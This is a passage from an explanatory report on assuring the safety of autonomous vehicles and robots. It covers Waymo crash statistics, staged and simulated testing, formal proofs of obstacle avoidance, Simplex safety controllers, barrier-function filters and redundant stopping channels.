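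An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has checked the comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had (95 per cent interval about 59 to 75 per cent). Injury crashes were down by 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types and needs no mileage data, is consistent with these results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

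The institute found that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their rates.

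Streetsblog's headline also makes the more basic objection that human drivers are a poor standard. The average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted people. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to estimate. Even if it were half the average, Waymo's injury rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs. Newer cars don't explain the gap either. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models.

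This is convincing evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. It is also good evidence for a lot of software, though the software had help from expensive sensors, remote assistants and a company that chooses the roads. The figures exclude freeways, where Waymo stopped driving altogether because of trouble with construction zones.

Waymo acknowledges some of the limits. It doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are only now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which would be enough only if nobody had died. Waymo also says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it decides before each release using other methods.

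The 271.3 million miles also come from many different releases, which Waymo pools because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The pooled record is therefore better evidence of how well Waymo develops software in general than of how safe next month's release will be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good releases, that probability is 21/22, which leaves a chance of almost 5 per cent that the next one is bad.

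Waymo can at least judge a software release's effect on common injuries after deploying it. Over 22 million miles, human drivers would have about 83 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about 15 at their average rate. A release that doubled Waymo's injury crash rate would stand out within a few weeks.

### How can a safe average hide a dangerous habit?

Crash statistics would not have flagged the August 2025 software release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, since Waymo knew of no collisions from it. These statistics leave out cases where a car drives past a child without hitting them.

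The crash figures would hardly have changed even if some children had been hit. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 377. A fault then makes its cars pass stopped school buses 500 times a year, and one pass in a hundred injures a child. The fleet now has 72 injury crashes a year, and its advantage over human drivers falls from 82 to 81 per cent. The company could truthfully advertise its cars as far safer than human drivers while they injured five children a year in a way almost any parent would consider inexcusable.

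For this reason, Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that being safer than a human driver is not enough. They object to transferring risk from one group to another, even if the total falls, and to leaving an unreasonably dangerous feature in place because the car is safer overall. The fleet still prevents 305 injury crashes a year, as a strict utilitarian might point out. That is a good reason to keep the cars on the road but not to keep the fault, because the company can repair it and also save the people it would harm.

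Somebody has to look for the behaviour to find such a habit, instead of waiting for an injury. NHTSA did this when it opened its investigation. It had one media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus, but concluded from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been earlier incidents. A regulator could also require companies to report how often their cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it. A warehouse could similarly count how often its robot comes within half a metre of someone without slowing down.

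### What do simulation and staged tests add?

Testers can make dangerous situations happen more often than they do in normal use. Suppose someone steps in front of the warehouse robot, close enough to require an immediate stop, once every 1,000 hours. A tester who waits for 3,000 such events needs 3 million hours. If she stages them with a dummy on a rail, at five minutes each, she needs 250 hours, or about six weeks of ordinary working days. If the robot stops every time, then by the rule of three its chance of failing is less than one in a thousand per event. With one event every 1,000 hours, that means less than one failure per million hours, which is the limit for level d.

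Her result holds only if the dummy is as hard to detect as a real person and the events in the warehouse really occur only once in 1,000 hours. If they occur once in 10 hours, the failure rate could be a hundred times higher. Salako and colleagues describe the same conditions in general terms. The tester may make difficult kinds of event more frequent, but the mixture of cases within each kind has to match real use. It doesn't match if real workers sometimes crouch and the dummy never does.

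She has also tested only one kind of event. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours the robot meets something nobody anticipated, and that it reacts dangerously in half of those cases. That alone produces 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, fifty times the limit for level d, and she would not discover it however many tests she ran with dummies on rails.

Simulation makes it much cheaper to test many robots at once. A company with 10,000 processors, each simulating a warehouse in real time, could complete 3 million hours of testing in under two weeks without endangering anyone. In 1993, Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing helped only with slow systems. If a program gets one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing can show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in just over a year. A robot's controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so there is no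 idle time to skip. Cheap processors have largely removed that obstacle for level d, but someone or something still has to decide whether the robot behaved correctly each time.

The bigger problem is that more simulated hours reduce only the error due to chance. If half of a robot's dangerous failures come from things the simulator leaves out, such as wet floors and reflective wrap, a perfect result over a billion simulated hours provides no evidence about that half. In the paired trials by Peng and colleagues, violation rates in simulation had almost no correlation with those on a real arm. A developer who wants to rely on simulated rates therefore has to measure how well they predict real ones, which requires some of the physical testing that simulation was supposed to replace.

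Waymo has used simulation in a way that needs fewer assumptions about how often things happen. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more impressive, because the first role is easy for software that obeys the speed limit and can't be drunk. But the reconstructions contain only mistakes that human drivers make. They leave out mistakes specific to software, such as pulling past a stopped school bus because a prediction program decided that the car was blocking the bus.

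A tester can also search deliberately for failures, for example by having a program vary the lighting, the floor and a simulated worker's path until the robot hits the worker. A single collision that could happen in a real warehouse is enough to show that something is wrong. But the number of collisions found isn't a failure rate, because the program chose the situations for being difficult. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to know how much more common each situation was in the search than it is in reality. If crouching workers were 1,000 times as common in the search, each collision with one counts as a thousandth of a collision.

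A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Engineers can test a bridge with twice the traffic it will ever carry and then trust it with lighter loads, because the strain increases predictably with the load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of difficulty. It fails on particular combinations of events that may not look difficult, so a robot can avoid a crowd of runners in simulation and then hit a man who is standing still with a ladder.

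## Can mathematical proof show that control software is safe?

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, while a test covers only those that somebody ran. If engineers could prove that a robot's program never drives into anything, they would not need the millions of failure-free hours of testing that it takes to demonstrate performance level d. They can already prove this for some programs. But every proof is about a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, so it applies to the real robot only as far as that description is accurate.

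### What does a proof consist of?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what must always or never happen. This requires a mathematical model of how the program selects actions, how the machine moves and what may happen around it. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification, and a program called a theorem prover can check each step. For systems with finitely many states, a model checker can instead go through every possible run.

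A proof needs a more precise specification than a tester does. A tester can ask that a robot "should not collide with obstacles" and decide later whether a slow bump counts. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, required the distance between robot and obstacle to stay above zero at all times, so even a slow bump would violate it. They also point out that a proof, like a simulation, uses a model and can't show whether that model is realistic. A road test doesn't have this weakness because it uses the real robot on a real floor.

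### How much room does a robot need?

The simplest robot in their study drives forwards along curves among obstacles that stand still. Its controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. It can always brake, which slows the robot at a rate b. If the robot has stopped, it can stay where it is. It can also speed up at a rate A, but only if the gap to the nearest obstacle is greater than

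v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is the robot's current speed.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the robot speeds up and can't change its mind for the full ε seconds. In that time it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a distance of

(v + Aε)²/2b = v²/2b + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2).

Adding the two distances gives the required gap.

That covers one decision, but a robot makes thousands, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no decision can make false. Here the invariant is that the gap is greater than v²/2b, the distance the robot needs to stop. It is true at the start because the robot is standing still, away from any obstacle. Speeding up keeps it true because the rule above leaves enough room. Braking keeps it true because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, vt − bt²/2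 after t seconds. A stopping distance is never negative, so the gap is always greater than zero and the robot never touches the obstacle.

This short argument covers motion in a straight line. Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X for the full proof, which also covers curves. The full proof holds for all values of v, b, A and ε, so a manufacturer can fit better brakes and put the new value into the formula without redoing the proof.

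The proof also exposed a gap in the dynamic window algorithm, the well-known obstacle-avoidance method on which the model is based. The algorithm's original safety condition requires only the braking distance, v²/2b, and ignores reaction time. For a robot that moves at 1 metre a second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, speeds up at 1 and reacts within 0.1 seconds, the old condition requires 0.25 metres and the proven one 0.41. Testers could easily miss the 16-centimetre difference if the robot usually reacts faster than its limit. According to KeYmaera's *Case Study*, researchers who tried to verify a surgical robot's control algorithm instead proved that it was unsafe in general, then designed a replacement and proved that the new one was safe for all possible inputs.

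If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only 1 metre per second squared, the required gap grows to 0.71 metres. But the program still uses the old figure, so it lets the robot speed up with an obstacle just over 0.41 metres away. The robot reaches 1.1 metres per second before it starts to brake, and hits the obstacle at almost 0.8 metres per second. The team's safety theorem for this program is still true, but it assumes stronger braking than the robot has on this floor.

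Mitsch and colleagues have a version of the theorem that allows for reduced braking. If the designer specifies that the brakes may deliver as little as half their normal force, the formula gives a gap of 0.71 metres and the robot stops in time. But the designer has to choose the worst case in advance. If ice could reduce braking to a tenth of normal, the gap at the same speed would be 3.1 metres, and the robot would have to drive much more slowly all year, even though its warehouse may never have ice.

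### What counts as safe when the obstacle is a person?

A person can walk into a stationary robot, so Mitsch and colleagues proved weaker properties than that contact never happens. "Passive safety" means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The proof assumes nothing about other people and vehicles except a top speed. "Passive friendly safety" means that the robot also leaves others enough room to react and stop. The table gives the gap for the same robot on a dry floor, calculated from their formulas for a worker who walks at up to 1.6 metres a second.

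| Property | Assumption about the obstacle | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never moves | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | It moves at up to 1.6 m/s | 1.45 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also reacts within 0.5 s and then slows at 2 m/s² | 2.89 m |

A company could truthfully advertise a robot as "proven safe" after proving any one of the properties in these rows. With passive safety, the robot may still stop directly in front of a worker who has no time to avoid it. Passive friendly safety prevents that, unless the worker is distracted and takes two seconds to notice the robot. All three properties also assume that a stationary robot is harmless to a person who can stop in time. This is reasonable for a low wheeled base, but not for a humanoid that may topple when it stops.

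A robot that never moves would meet the condition in every row, so the team also proved that its robots can reach a destination. One of these proofs shows that a robot can cross an intersection without a collision, as long as the other vehicle keeps moving at or above some minimum speed. Otherwise the proof would fail, because the other vehicle could stop in the intersection and never leave.

### Do the limits of mathematics rule this out?

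Several famous results set limits on what anyone can verify, and people sometimes cite them as if they made proofs of safety impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what programs do, rather than of how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property. For example, an engineer could take any program P and write a controller that keeps a robot's arm still while it runs P, then swings the arm at full speed if P finishes. The controller is dangerous exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could tell whether any controller is dangerous could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

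The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

A software-controlled robot can be modelled as a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions, such as "brake now", with continuous motion. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will ever reach a particular state, such as contact with a person. This is true even for hybrid systems in which every quantity changes at a constant rate between decisions.

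Neural networks, which most learned controllers use, can take too long to verify. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of network, it is NP-complete to determine whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Checking one particular input is quick, but no known method quickly finds such an input in every case. Each unit in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 64 units have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Good verifiers can rule out most combinations in large groups, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that existing tools work only for relatively small networks, far below the size of the models that now control many research robots.

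These results rule out a method that works for every program, or one that is always fast. But a robot maker needs a proof for only one program, and can write that program so that a proof is possible. Mitsch and colleagues had to do this. Describing the robot's direction with an angle and its sine and cosine, as engineers usually do, would have led to arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. They instead treated the sine and cosine as two additional variables with their own equations of motion, which left formulas that an algorithm can always decide, although it may take a long time.

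The results still suggest that proving a very large network safe after training is likely to be difficult. Nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible for a particular network, but training alone does not make the network easy to verify.

### A proof about one stop command

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows how narrow a proof about a real robot can be. The researchers used a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. They left its ordinary navigation software unverified and added a tiny program to monitor the robot. The program's only rule was to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle came within five centimetres.

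The team used a model checker to check every possible run of the monitor's decision-making. They proved that whenever the monitor records that the robot is too close to something, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also modelled the software that passes speed commands to the wheels, and proved that it replaces every command with zero after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

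The proof uses "eventually" where the rule has "immediately", because the model checker could not handle explicit times. A robot that stopped after an hour would therefore satisfy the proven statement. The statement also refers only to the monitor's belief that the robot has stopped. The monitor's code adds this belief as soon as it has issued the stop command, without measuring the wheels, so the statement would remain true even if the brakes had failed.

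A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds can stop within five centimetres only if it is travelling at less than about 0.3 metres a second. At 1 metre a second it would hit the obstacle, even though the monitor had worked exactly as the team proved it would. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers stopping distance, which the Safe-ROS proof leaves out.

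Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their proofs don't cover how the laser scanner's readings are processed, the messages between programs, the operating system or the safety of the robot as a whole. The proof about speed commands also applies to a model of the code, while the robot runs a separate version in another programming language. The team tested the robot in a laboratory among cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving, and it stopped every time. Those tests provide evidence about the parts the proofs left out, but the team doesn't report how many tests it ran.

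### Can a large learned controller have a small part that someone can prove safe?

Corsi and colleagues tried to avoid the size problem by dividing the controller in two. A large model converts the camera image and the instruction into a short summary, a list of numbers between −1 and 1. A much smaller network takes this summary, along with a few safety readings such as distances from a laser scanner, and outputs the movement. The small network has two layers of 32 units and roughly 2,000 parameters, compared with about 256 million parameters for the large model in one version.

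The team verified only the small network. One of its indoor rules is never to drive forwards when the three middle distances are all below 20 centimetres. The verification covered every possible summary from the large model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether that model interprets the scene correctly. Nobody can verify the large model, and it can send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't make the robot break a rule in the certified situations.

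However, the verifier could not certify every situation. The table shows the share of the small network's possible inputs that the verifier certified in simulation, and how often the robot broke a rule or collided without further protection.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Time needed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target on a flat playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0.0% |
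| Indoor driving, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% |
| Indoor driving, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% |
| Outdoor driving | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% |

The verifier certified a larger share of the input range for one of the two indoor controllers, yet that controller had twice the violation rate of the other. This is possible because the share does not reflect how often the robot receives the certified inputs. A robot that spends most of its day close to furniture may spend much of that time receiving inputs the verifier did not certify. A run-time filter covered the uncertified inputs and reduced measured violations to zero in all four tasks.

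Even for the certified inputs, the guarantee is probabilistic. In the simulated tasks, the verifier's target was 99.99 per cent confidence that no more than 0.5 per cent of those inputs break a rule. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing could give for so many inputs, but it is weaker than the theorem about the gap, which has no exceptions.

The rules leave out a lot. Each one forbids a movement at a single moment and takes no account of where an obstacle is going. The indoor robot chooses a movement every quarter of a second. In that time, a worker walking towards it covers 40 centimetres, twice the distance at which the rules begin to apply. The robot also measures its eleven distances 18 degrees apart, so neighbouring beams are about 30 centimetres apart at a range of one metre, and a table leg can easily stand between them.

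On the real robot, the software replaces any missing reading with the maximum distance, three metres. So if shiny pallet wrap returned no reflection, the small network would receive the same number as it would for open floor. The certificate would remain valid while the robot drove into the pallet.

That robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the filter on, while 27.8 per cent of trials ended in a collision with it off. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement helps. But a robot with a true collision rate of 15 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 trials without a collision. Corsi and colleagues add that their method can't yet handle rules that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

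### What happens to a proof after an update?

Proofs have an advantage over test hours when the software changes, because a computer can recheck them. Corsi and colleagues certified each of their networks in less than an hour, while a fleet of 1,000 robots would need four months to repeat a test to level d. Mitsch and colleagues let the controller make any choice that respects the gap, so programmers can replace its route planner without a new proof.

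A company has to remember to repeat the check, though. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how proofs can go out of date when engineers run them separately from the rest of the safety argument. The team's tools automatically translate requirements from restricted English into logic, choose a suitable verifier and add the result to the argument. The team tried them on systems including a robot that removes screws and adapts when it finds a new type. A person still has to write down any changes to the requirements.

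Yan and colleagues treat a proof as one piece of evidence in an assurance case, which breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each one. An example they reproduce relies on the assumption that "All hazards have been identified". No theorem prover can check that assumption, because a hazard nobody has thought of isn't in the model.

### Can anyone write down what "harm" means?

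Some researchers hope to prove much more than that a stop command works. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people should require proofs that powerful AI systems, and the hardware they run on, meet human specifications. An AI system could search for these proofs itself. People would not have to trust it, because a short, simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

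In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. He doubts that anyone can model that world, or measure its current state, in enough detail for a strong guarantee. Better proof-finding would not help with this. An AI system that could prove any true theorem in a second could prove one about a car's safe following distance, but someone would still have to find out how well the tyres grip.

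Supporters can reply that a model doesn't need to be detailed if it is cautious. Mitsch and colleagues assumed only that a worker could walk anywhere at up to a certain speed, so their proof covers every path she could take. This reply is convincing for collisions in a warehouse, because a few bounds on speed, braking and reaction time capture most of what matters. It is less convincing for more complex tasks. Nobody has a comparable bound for how a torn box will behave in a gripper, and a bound loose enough to cover every possible box might prevent the robot from lifting any.

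A separate difficulty is that "harm" has no agreed formula. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for automated laboratories, gives the example of a trained chemist who recognises the signs that a reaction is about to run out of control. Once software makes the decisions, someone has to write that knowledge down, although the chemist may never have put it into words. The same problem affected RoboGuard, the plan checker, which let harmful plans through when a condition for "harm nobody" was missing or wrong.

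One answer is to specify particular things that must not happen, rather than define harm in general. The limits on contact force for each part of the body are already numerical, and a proof that a robot never exceeds them would be useful. But the robot could still gently move someone's wheelchair out of reach, so the maker would need separate rules against that and against blocking a fire exit. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a proof that a household robot will never harm anyone, but weak against a proof that a wheeled base will keep its distance from the racks.

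Even the narrower proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, which have failure rates, as components do. Suppose a warehouse roof leaks once in 5,000 hours, and each leak makes the floor wetter than the proof allows. The proof then can't support a claim of fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, which is too high even for performance level a. To claim level d, the owner would need evidence that the assumption fails less than once in a million hours. Alternatively, the maker could redo the calculation for a wet floor and accept a gap of 0.71 metres instead of 0.41. The proof would then hold even when the roof leaked.

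## Can a separate safety controller make up for software nobody can verify?

Engineers can prove that a short program keeps a wheeled base away from the racks, but nobody can do the same for a large learned controller that plans and carries out the robot's work. Engineers can still run the two together, so that the large controller does the work and a small, thoroughly checked program overrides it before the robot gets into a situation it can't get out of.

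### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this idea, known as the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients take painkillers by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the button is pressed. Sha's other example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

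A robot with this design has a main controller, a backup controller that can do something simple such as braking, and a decision module that chooses between them. The choice depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on, allowing for its inertia. A machine can leave the recoverable states before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is in a state where no controller can prevent the crash.

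Before passing on a command, the decision module calculates what state the robot would be in one step later. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through, and otherwise the backup takes over. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and both the permitted commands and the backup keep it in one.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a rack at 1.0 metre per second. Its brakes slow it at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the gap ten times a second, the robot travels 0.1 metres between checks. The module therefore lets the robot keep its speed while the gap is at least 0.3 metres, and applies the brakes fully when the gap is smaller.

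This reasoning makes no assumptions about how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, which would remove much of the difficulty with updates. But they see the design as a way to add confidence, not as a substitute for any confidence in the main controller.

Even the backup can be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's plans while the machine is running. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, the design used neural networks to provably prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. This could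 suit a robot whose best way of stopping is learned, although the check is only as good as the model it uses to predict the robot's motion.

### A filter that intervenes gradually

Braking fully at the last moment is hard on the load and alarming for anyone nearby. A safety filter can intervene earlier and more gently by using a control barrier function, a formula for the robot's remaining safety margin. For the warehouse robot approaching a rack, the margin is

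h = d − v²/2a,

where d is the gap, v the speed and a the braking rate. This is the gap minus the distance the robot needs to stop. Hobbs and colleagues use the same margin, apart from a constant factor, for a car approaching a wall.

The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α limits how fast the margin may shrink relative to its current size. With α at 2 per second, a margin of 0.5 metres may shrink at no more than 1 metre per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. After t seconds the margin is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

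To turn this into a limit on commands, let u be the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/a. The condition becomes

−v − vu/a ≥ −αh, or u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Full braking (u = −a) satisfies this limit whenever h is zero or more, so the filter always has a safe command available. If the main controller's command breaks the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command.

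The table shows what happens if the main controller commands the robot to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Each row assumes the robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second when it reaches that gap.

| Gap to rack | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.5 m/s² | Speed up, as requested |
| 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m/s² | Speed up, as requested |
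| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0 | Hold the present speed |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | −1.0 m/s² | Brake gently |
| 0.2 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | Brake fully |

If the filter ran throughout, the robot would slow down well before the last row. For a robot moving at constant speed, the filter starts to limit it at 0.7 metres, while the Simplex module intervenes only at 0.3 metres. The filter makes the ride smoother, but the robot spends more time moving slowly near racks. A higher α would let the robot stay fast for longer, but it would then brake harder.

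Researchers disagree about whether Simplex systems or safety filters behave better near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a Simplex system may chatter, with its output jumping between the main controller's commands and the backup's. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead attributes chattering to safety filters, and recommends Simplex for robots with little computing power. The two designs are closely related. Yang, Islam and colleagues, for example, used barrier mathematics to find the recoverable states for a Simplex system.

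A filter like this takes only a few lines of code, so a manufacturer could add it to robots already in service. It is probably the best software safeguard against an unverified main controller.

### What has to be true for it to work?

Both designs work only if the robot senses the danger, has an accurate model of how it moves, has enough time and force to act, and can reach a safe state.

A system called Auto GCAS on American F-16 fighters meets all of these conditions. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it works. It compares the predicted path of a recovery with stored terrain data, so the danger can't appear without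 warning. It has one simple manoeuvre, which suits the F-16 because engineers understand well how it flies, and the aircraft is safe once it is climbing.

Safety is harder to prove in an aisle with people in it. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 1.0 metre a second, and the nearest object its scanner detects is ten metres ahead. Its margin is 9.8 metres. Then a worker steps out from behind a shelf, 0.3 metres in front of the robot. The proof that the margin stays positive assumed that the gap would shrink only as fast as the robot moved, but the gap suddenly shrank by 9.7 metres.

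Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre a second when a woman appears 0.3 metres in front of it. The robot travels 0.1 metres in the 0.1 seconds it needs to react, then another 0.2 metres while braking. If she stands still, it stops just as it reaches her. If she is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, they collide after about 0.12 seconds, when the robot has barely started braking and is still moving at 0.96 metres a second. Even a perfect safety controller could not prevent this collision, because the robot was no longer in a recoverable state when she appeared.

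The filter could have prevented it by treating the edge of every shelf as a place where someone might appear. The robot would have to pass each shelf at no more than 0.18 metres a second to stop before a worker walking towards it from 0.3 metres away reached it. This would require only a software change, but the robot would take more than five times as long to pass each shelf.

The margin also has to account for the obstacle's movement, but the formula above treats the obstacle as stationary. If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the margin shrinks at that rate even under full braking, so with α at 2 the filter has no permitted command once h falls below 0.8 metres. Programmers can correct this by also subtracting from the margin the distance the worker walks while the robot brakes, 1.6v/a.

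The formula overstates the margin on a wet floor, as does a proof that assumes dry concrete. Hobbs and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible disturbances, but the robot must then keep a larger margin all the time.

The safety calculation also takes time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers ignore the deadline by which a correction has to take effect. If the decision took 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, the warehouse robot would travel another 0.2 metres before it started braking, which is equal to its braking distance.

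Finally, the robot needs a safe state to go to, but a humanoid that loses power may fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company added a safety controller outside its Digit robot, but this introduced a new danger because the robot fell over when communication between the two failed.

### Why does a safety controller need its own hardware?

If a safety filter runs on the robot's main computer and that computer freezes, the filter freezes too, and the motors may keep following the last command they received. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. It doesn't help if the operating system that both controllers run on fails.

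Sha requires that the simple controller always runs on time and that faults in the complex software can't corrupt it. The surest way to achieve both is to give the simple controller its own processor. Sha's group worked on putting it directly onto a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't reach it. By comparison, Benjumea and colleagues' proof about a stop command did not cover the operating system. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that engineers have to trust whatever component lets the safety controller veto the main one.

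The safety controller needs its own sensors, because dirt on a shared scanner could hide a person from both it and the main computer. It also needs its own way to stop the motors, such as a circuit that cuts their power and applies the brakes even while the main computer is commanding full speed. If the two share a power supply, the brakes have to engage automatically when that supply fails.

Separate hardware can still act on bad information. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and plausible readings. Without such checks, a failed navigation unit might cause Auto GCAS to roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground.

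In *Building Safer Robots* (2012), Woodman, Winfield and colleagues tested a protection system that blocks a robot's unsafe actions. They introduced faults into the sensors and controllers of a simulated mobile robot, and the system handled them consistently. This shows that such a system can work for faults someone has thought of. A simulation can't show whether dust, heat or a loose connector would disable the controller and the protection system together.

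A software update can make better use of separate safety hardware if the robot already has it. Without that hardware, a safety filter installed by an update will share many of the main controller's failures.

### How much does a second channel help?

Suppose a robot has two complete stopping channels, each with its own scanner, processor and brake circuit. Each fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and either can stop the robot alone. Multiplying the two figures to get 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the channels never fail for the same reason. But one overheated cabinet could disable both processors, or a mechanic could enter the same wrong setting in both channels.

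If 2 per cent of each channel's failures have causes that disable both, the shared failures alone occur at a rate of

0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

This is two thousand times higher than the result of the simple multiplication. The robot can't do better than this, however reliable the channels are in other respects, and a third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help.

The remaining failures are independent, and they matter if nobody notices the first one. Suppose each channel has λ independent failures per hour, and engineers test both channels every T hours and repair any fault. Both channels will then fail independently within the same test interval at a rate of about λ²T per hour.

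| Time between tests | Independent double failures per hour | Shared failures per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One week | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One year | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ |

With daily tests, the function is well within performance level d, but with yearly tests its failure rate slightly exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁶. Software can help by running many of these tests automatically. But testing every minute instead of every day would hardly change the total, because the shared failures would remain. To reduce those, the manufacturer has to make the channels more different, for example by using different kinds of sensor or putting the processors in separate cabinets.

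Duplicating software helps even less. Two copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so they fail on the same inputs. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise a crouching worker. Different programs may share fewer mistakes, but Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, that the degree of diversity mattered less to Sha than having one simple, reliable component that could keep the critical functions going.

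### Agility's plan for Digit 5

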